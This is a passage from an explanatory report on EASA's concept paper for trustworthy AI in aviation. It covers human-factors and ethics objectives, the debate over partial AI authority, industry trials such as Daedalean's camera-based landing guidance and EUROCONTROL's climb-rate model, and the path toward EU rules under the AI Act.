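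In early 2024, EASA thought that existing technology might be enough for Levels 1 and 2A, but that Level 2B would probably need further breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Many of these objectives therefore describe future systems.

### Speech, gestures and other interfaces

Most of the interface objectives apply only to systems that use the relevant type of interface. Natural speech needs no special training, but it is easy to misunderstand. A system that uses it must process what the end user says and acknowledge the intention (HF-10). It must also detect when the end user may have missed part of a message (HF-11) or misunderstood it (HF-12), and then resolve the problem (HF-13). It should not talk over other conversations (HF-14). Because a humanlike voice can make people expect too much, the system must also give information on what it can and cannot do (HF-15).

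The alternative is procedural language, which has a small vocabulary and a strict word order, as in radio calls between pilots and controllers. It leaves less room for misinterpretation, but people have to remember the commands, so it should be easy to learn (HF-16). Gestures should be intuitive (HF-17), for example pointing a finger up for a climb and down for a descent. The system must ignore accidental gestures (HF-18), recognise what the end user intends (HF-19) and confirm it (HF-20).

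End users must be able to turn natural speech off and still receive the information another way (HF-21). The system should assess how well a spoken dialogue is going (HF-22) and switch between natural and procedural language when necessary (HF-23). Under HF-23, EASA recommends switching to procedural language when performance degrades, which is inconsistent with its statement under HF-21 that procedural language is no substitute when noise or stress degrades speech recognition. The system should also combine or change interfaces to suit the task (HF-24) and the end user's condition and preferences (HF-25). If a pilot is talking to air traffic control, for instance, the system should show a message on a screen instead of speaking it.

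### Human error and system failure

EASA expects AI to bring new kinds of human error. People may accept a wrong output without checking it, and this becomes more likely as the AI level rises from 1B to 2A to 2B. They may also leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it.

Applicants should reduce the likelihood of errors caused by poor design (HF-26), mainly through studies and tests with real users. They should do the same for errors in teamwork between people and AI (HF-27). EASA proposes addressing these with a counterpart to crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share work. If a system replaces one of two people, the new procedures for checking each other's work must be at least as effective as the old ones. Some errors will still happen, so the system should tolerate them (HF-28), provide opportunities to detect them (HF-29) and inform the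 end user of them (HF-30).

When the system itself fails, it should diagnose the failure and present the relevant information to the end user (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32) and help carry it out (HF-33). It should also inform the end user that it keeps logs of failures (HF-34). The system can meet these objectives only if enough of it still works to diagnose the failure. If it fails completely, the end user depends on backup equipment and manual procedures, which EASA mentions as possible contingency plans.

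### The ethics-based assessment

The ethics-based assessment (ET-01) follows a list of questions that the European Commission's expert group published in 2020 under seven headings: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. EASA adapted the wording to aviation and linked most questions to objectives elsewhere in the paper.

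The expert group asked whether people could be confused about whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, and whether the system could make end users rely on it too much. It also asked about a "stop button" to abort an operation. EASA replaced this with a way for the end user to override the operation safely, because a stop button may not suit every system; an aircraft, for example, cannot simply stop in flight.

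Some objectives add duties that a safety assessment would not normally include. Applicants must tell end users that they are working with AI and whether it records personal data (ET-05), and must analyse the system's environmental impact (ET-06). They must also identify the new skills people need (ET-07) and the risk that people lose existing ones (ET-08). Measures against skill loss should be stricter at Level 2B than at Level 2A, since a pilot who rarely performs a task may no longer do it well when the system fails. ET-03 covers data protection, and ET-04 covers unfair bias, but only where it could harm performance or safety. The paper leaves questions about jobs and democracy to other authorities.

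ET-02 is the strictest as written, since the system must carry "no risk" of creating overreliance, emotional attachment or addictive behaviour, or of manipulating the end user. Elsewhere aviation accepts small, controlled risks, and the paper lists overreliance among the errors to expect. Taken literally, ET-02 would rule out the paper's own radio frequency example, which carries an acknowledged risk of overreliance. EASA offers a more workable criterion, that end users can still oversee the system, and asks applicants to verify this in testing.

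### Partial authority and the pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could be read as "granting operational authority, even limited, to AI systems" in safety-critical settings. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach their decisions. These comments are about the later draft rules, not Issue 02, but those rules also classify systems by their authority.

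In Issue 02, EASA holds that at Level 2 the end user oversees the system, can override it at any time and stays accountable for the operation. At Level 2A this largely answers the objection, because the end user keeps full authority. Even so, the association's demand, read strictly, would rule out a system that decides by itself to continue a landing.

The objection is much stronger at Level 2B. EASA defines authority as deciding without the other member's approval, and a 2B system can do this for some decisions. This is the limited operational authority that the pilots oppose. It is still compatible with the end user's right to intervene, because being able to reverse a decision is different from having to approve it. A captain has the same relationship with a first officer. But the first officer is a licensed professional who can also be held responsible, whereas a pilot working with a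 virtual co-pilot would answer for decisions that no person had approved.

The right to intervene is also useful only if the pilot notices a bad decision in time. In the Proxima scenario, a single pilot is descending towards Frankfurt when the autopilot fails. The pilot has to fly by hand, while Proxima can take over navigation, the radio and the management of failures. EASA designed such scenarios to keep the pilot busy, so the pilot has less time to check Proxima's decisions when Proxima is making more of them. Proxima would also detect whether the pilot had become incapacitated, but the use case does not explain who could override Proxima in that case.

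"Partial authority" is therefore consistent with the promise of constant human control only if trials show that a busy pilot can spot and reverse the system's mistakes. In Issue 02, EASA asks for user testing but sets no pass mark for this ability. It expected no change to the certification framework for aircraft systems up to Level 2A, but thought that Level 2B would need new guidance, revised rules on crews and operating procedures, and possibly changes to the certification specifications.

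## How industry has used the paper, and its path into rules, 2022 to 2026

EASA tried out its objectives mostly on systems that companies and air traffic organisations were already developing, and described these trials in an annex to Issue 02. In the annex, EASA calls the guidelines only "partially applied". It wanted to know whether the objectives were practical, and did not expect any one system to meet them all. Coverage is uneven, with about 14 pages on a landing aid and a single page for four cases on emissions and safety management.

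### Daedalean's landing guidance

The most complete airborne example is a camera-based landing system from Daedalean, the start-up that had worked with EASA on the two earlier reports. It is meant for small private aircraft flying in daylight and good visibility. The system finds hard-surface runways in the camera image, and the pilot selects one. The display then shows how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system would. One neural network finds the runway, and a second works out its geometry from an enlarged section of the image. Conventional software turns that geometry into a position and smooths it over time.

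EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because it only displays information. Connecting it to an autopilot would raise it to Level 2 or higher. Even at Level 1A, a fault could contribute to a hazardous failure, the second most severe category. Failures of that severity normally require assurance level B, and Issue 02 does not accept supervised learning at that level. A real product would therefore need protection outside the AI/ML constituent to justify a lower level. Yet the annex lists no extra protection, on the grounds that the system can meet all the learning assurance and explainability objectives.

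The operational domain covers altitude, approach angle, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) adds at least the brightness and contrast of the image. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report on a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the numerical limits. The system should work from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, on approach angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees. Visibility must exceed 4 kilometres, the sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and snow must not cover the runway markings. These limits don't restrict the sun's direction, so an approach straight into a low sun may be within them.

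Daedalean's handling of data is the strongest part of the case. Annotators marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and reviewers checked their work. The developers took account of runways and landings when splitting the data, so that the test set included runways new to the model. A separate group created the test set, and nobody labelled it until testing began. To check stability, the developers retrained the model several times on different parts of the data. They combined theory with measurements for the generalisation bound (LM-04), but the annex gives no figure for it.

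The display is also a good answer to the problem of valid explanations (EXP-17). It shows the pilot an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the system has found. If those corners match the real ones and the database has the correct runway width and slope, the computed position is right, whatever the network did internally. This works because the pilot can see what the network is meant to find, but an assistant that recommends a diversion has nothing comparable to display.

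Daedalean did not write out the full requirements for the system and its data (DA-02, DA-04 and DA-05), although EASA notes that they would be central to a real assessment. Daedalean also had only a plan for meeting the objectives on target hardware, which was to rely very little on the training computers and do most of the verification on the finished model in its final environment. The test flights used uncertified commercial hardware, so the most important part of the planned evidence did not exist yet.

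### The flight tests in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated a prototype on a Cessna 182 on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board. Balduzzi and colleagues, who did the work for Daedalean, conclude from two flights and eighteen approaches that the system performed well and that its failures were well understood, though the second conclusion is better supported than the first.

On the first approach, the system began giving guidance about 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. GPS was the best reference available, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. The developers had already flown 25 approaches to this runway to collect training data. When the pilot deliberately made sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

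The next runway was new to the network, and the system worked on two of the four approaches there. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is the safe way to fail. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway.

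The second flight started before sunset and ran into severe glare, then darkness. FAA pilots reported that the system failed to detect the runway in evening conditions when they could see it. The last landing was well outside the operating limits, so the system's failure to engage there is only weak evidence against it.

The annex relies on a detector that switches off the output when an image is too different from the training data (EXP-19). The detector was off during these flights because Daedalean had not finished it. It should catch errors like the one involving the river, but the flights provide no evidence that it would.

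Eighteen approaches are also far too few to establish reliability. Even if all eighteen had been perfect and independent, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 15% of approaches. The tests were much more useful for learning how the system fails and for showing that a small company can follow the W-shaped process through most of its steps.

### Taxiing, climb rates and landing intervals

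The write-up of Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, whose disputed classification came up earlier, is much less detailed. It covers the system's purpose, functions and AI level, but not learning assurance or test results. The system detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and stops, follows them or goes around them. Boeing planned to add cameras to identify the obstacles. The pilot monitors the system instead of steering. To find out what could go wrong, Boeing modelled the crew, the controllers and the aircraft as feedback loops and looked for unsafe commands. Boeing's research contract with EASA was still running in March 2024.

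EUROCONTROL, which manages Europe's air traffic network, supplied another case. Its computers calculate roughly 300 million flight trajectories a day, and errors in the expected climb and descent rates make these trajectories less accurate. EUROCONTROL trained a neural network with six hidden layers to predict the rates from inputs such as the aircraft type and the airports. It used about 370 million samples from January 2018 to September 2020. EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because it only makes existing predictions more precise.

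EUROCONTROL then replayed three days of traffic from 2020. With the new model, a network-level measure, for which EASA gives no unit, improved on average by 6.1% on 10 August, 5.5% on 14 February and 4.6% on 18 December. The first two dates fall within the period covered by the training data. 18 December falls outside it, so that day's gain, the smallest of the three, is probably the best guide to performance in service, though three days are too few to be sure.

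The test set has a similar weakness. EUROCONTROL set aside 5% of the data at random. If it drew individual samples instead of whole flights, points from the same climb ended up in both training and testing, a flaw that NASA's researchers had avoided when splitting video frames. The case also lists no generalisation bound, and EUROCONTROL had not yet investigated robustness, for example how the model handles an unknown airport or aircraft type. One safety assumption is that the model cannot make consecutive wrong predictions for different flights, because testing would reveal such a defect beforehand. But an unfamiliar aircraft type could cause consecutive errors that testing had not revealed.

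These gaps matter less than they would in a cockpit, because the software around the model checks each prediction and can return to the old calculation. The required software assurance level is 4, the lowest in EASA's table. Of the annex cases described here, this one has the clearest route to safe use, mainly because the old calculation has done the same job acceptably for years.

A second EUROCONTROL case uses machine learning to help space aircraft on final approach. In a headwind, aircraft fly more slowly over the ground, so keeping a fixed distance between them increases the time between landings and reduces the number that can land. Machine learning helps calculate a shorter distance that is still safe. EUROCONTROL develops the models, an approved design organisation builds them into equipment, and the air traffic service provider obtains approval for the changed system, so the provider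 is responsible for a model it did not train.

### Use outside the annex

Researchers have also used the paper as a checklist. In its *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, the SafeOPS project compared its finished work with EASA's guidance to identify what it still had to do.

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes its own process for assurance level D, where failures have only minor effects. It keeps DO-178C for the ordinary software and adds checks for the model and for its users. How strict the checks are depends on the assurance level, EASA's AI level and the complexity of the model. Automated tests cover the data, accuracy and robustness, and people review what can't be tested automatically. Each activity gets a score, and the weighted scores add up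 to a total out of 100. A total of 90 or more means "optimal assurance", 80 to 90 "strong", and below 60 "insufficient".

The trial system, Air Sight, uses YOLOv8, a widely available image recognition network, to identify military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. Its accuracy met the requirements overall but dropped with noise and in varying environmental conditions. The data lacked details on lighting and weather. Users had trouble interpreting the system's decisions in fast-changing scenes, and there was no structured procedure for updating the model after certification.

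Finding such problems is useful, but the total score hides them. Suppose the four processes (development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management) have equal weight. A system with 100 points on three of them and 20 on verification would still score 80, which counts as "strong assurance". EASA's objectives do not allow strength in one process to make up for weakness in another. Sridhar and colleagues also classify Air Sight as 2A because it needs human oversight. By EASA's definitions, a system that only identifies vehicles for a pilot or operator looks more like 1A, since it makes no decisions and takes no action itself. This suggests that the AI levels are easy to misread as a general scale of autonomy.

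In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues for reducing the burden by matching the effort to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. An approved organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool if it fully and independently checks everything the tool produces. If it relies on the output without such checks, it should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk. This is a better principle than a total score because it bases the effort on what would happen if the tool were wrong.

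### Certification projects and the question of approval

EASA can set extra requirements, called special conditions, in individual certification projects for novel features that the existing specifications do not cover. Under Issue 02, it can use the paper in a similar way through Certification Review Items. EASA also expected discussions in certification projects to help complete its suggested means of compliance, which suggests that it was already negotiating with some applicants by March 2024.

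Daedalean also developed a camera system that detects other aircraft. Leonardo, the Italian helicopter maker, tested it on two helicopters, and it detected traffic up to 2.5 nautical miles away. It did not have approval at the time, but Warwick, in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System*, described it as on track to become the first certified cockpit application of machine learning.

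EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved system either. It describes AI as moving from research into practical use and "already being explored" to assist aircrew and controllers. Neither source shows that EASA had approved any safety-related machine learning system by September 2026, or that industry met its forecast of a first certification in 2025. They do not rule out an approval, since Certification Review Items are not normally public.

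### The industry standard

An applicant also needs an accepted way of meeting the objectives, and EASA has looked to an industry standard for much of this. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, merged their AI committees in June 2019. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the joint committee had more than 500 members by 2021. SAE calls the committee's planned standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

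The concept paper sets objectives, while a standard could settle which methods are good enough to meet them. LM-04, for instance, calls for a generalisation bound but leaves the applicant to justify a method. With a standard, each applicant would not have to justify its choice alone. When Issue 02 appeared, the committee was still working on the standard, and EASA planned to update its suggested means of compliance as the work progressed.

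### The AI Act and the draft rules

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108. That article amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Issue 02 already dealt with most of these subjects, so EASA could build on it.

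According to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, rulemaking task RMT.0742 aims to meet the Act's requirements and enable the use of AI in aviation. EASA published the first draft under this task, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025.

The draft keeps trustworthiness as its central idea and still classifies systems by authority, so the pilots' objection applies to it. The biggest change is in legal form. Issue 02 contains objectives with "anticipated" means of compliance, whereas the NPA proposes "detailed specifications", the type of text EASA had issued for air traffic equipment in October 2023. The order of work has also changed. Issue 02 addresses every field covered by the Basic Regulation, while EASA says the NPA is meant to support the domains named in Article 108 first and allow for extension to others later.

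EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety while helping innovation. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the draft allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The consultation closed in February 2026. A month earlier, Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) urged training organisations to comment because the rules would directly affect their operations.

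According to Bailey, EASA planned to follow NPA 2025-07 with a second proposal in 2026 that would build the general framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the NPA among the agency's recent work but does not list the second proposal.

### What each domain would have to change

Issue 02 includes EASA's early view of this second step, and the amount of work differs greatly between domains. For aircraft design, the rules may have to specify which data form part of the approved design and which the company must keep. They also have to distinguish minor changes from major ones, so that a company that retrains its model knows whether it must go back to EASA for approval.

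Maintenance presents a more basic problem. The rules divide the work into tasks, and a person signs for each one and releases the aircraft to service. Level 1 systems fit this arrangement. Level 2 systems may fit too, but the need for a signature could limit what they do. At Level 3, an aircraft would stay in service until the system found a fault and withdrew it, instead of needing a person to declare it fit to fly. International agreement would also be harder to reach on maintenance than on design, because about a dozen countries are responsible for the design of large aeroplanes, while more than a hundred register aircraft and oversee their maintenance.

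Pilot training requirements are almost two decades old. EASA advises using AI systems first in ground lessons and simulators, where a mistake by the system cannot endanger a flight. It sees nothing in the main aerodrome regulation that would prevent the use of Level 1 and 2 systems, although Europe had no certification specifications yet for safety-related aerodrome equipment. It expects no change to environmental protection requirements for systems up to Level 2.

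### Proposed Issue 03

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, while the rulemaking was under way, and asked for comments by 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The proposed issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

At Level 3, the end user may supervise from a distance or be absent. This removes a safeguard that Issue 02 relies on heavily, a pilot or controller who can understand the system and take over. Many of its human factors objectives depend on that person and have no obvious equivalent when nobody is there.

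In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, guided by rewards for good results. There is no fixed set of labelled examples for an assessor to check, and the situations the model encounters depend partly on its own choices. The usual generalisation bounds assume independent samples from a fixed source, so they do not apply directly.

Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and knowledge instead of learned parameters, which should make it easier to trace. By 2024, EASA had noticed that some applicants were returning to such methods because of aviation's strict safety standards. It did not intend to reopen the approval of rule-based software it had already certified.

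EASA's September 2026 paper also lists a Level 0, absent from Issue 02, for systems that process information with no direct contact with an end user and no link to decisions. In the paper, EASA acknowledges that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, by reducing existing risks or allowing improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. It does not offer lighter requirements for these applications, and says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA still called the June text a proposed issue, so Issue 02 remained the latest final version.
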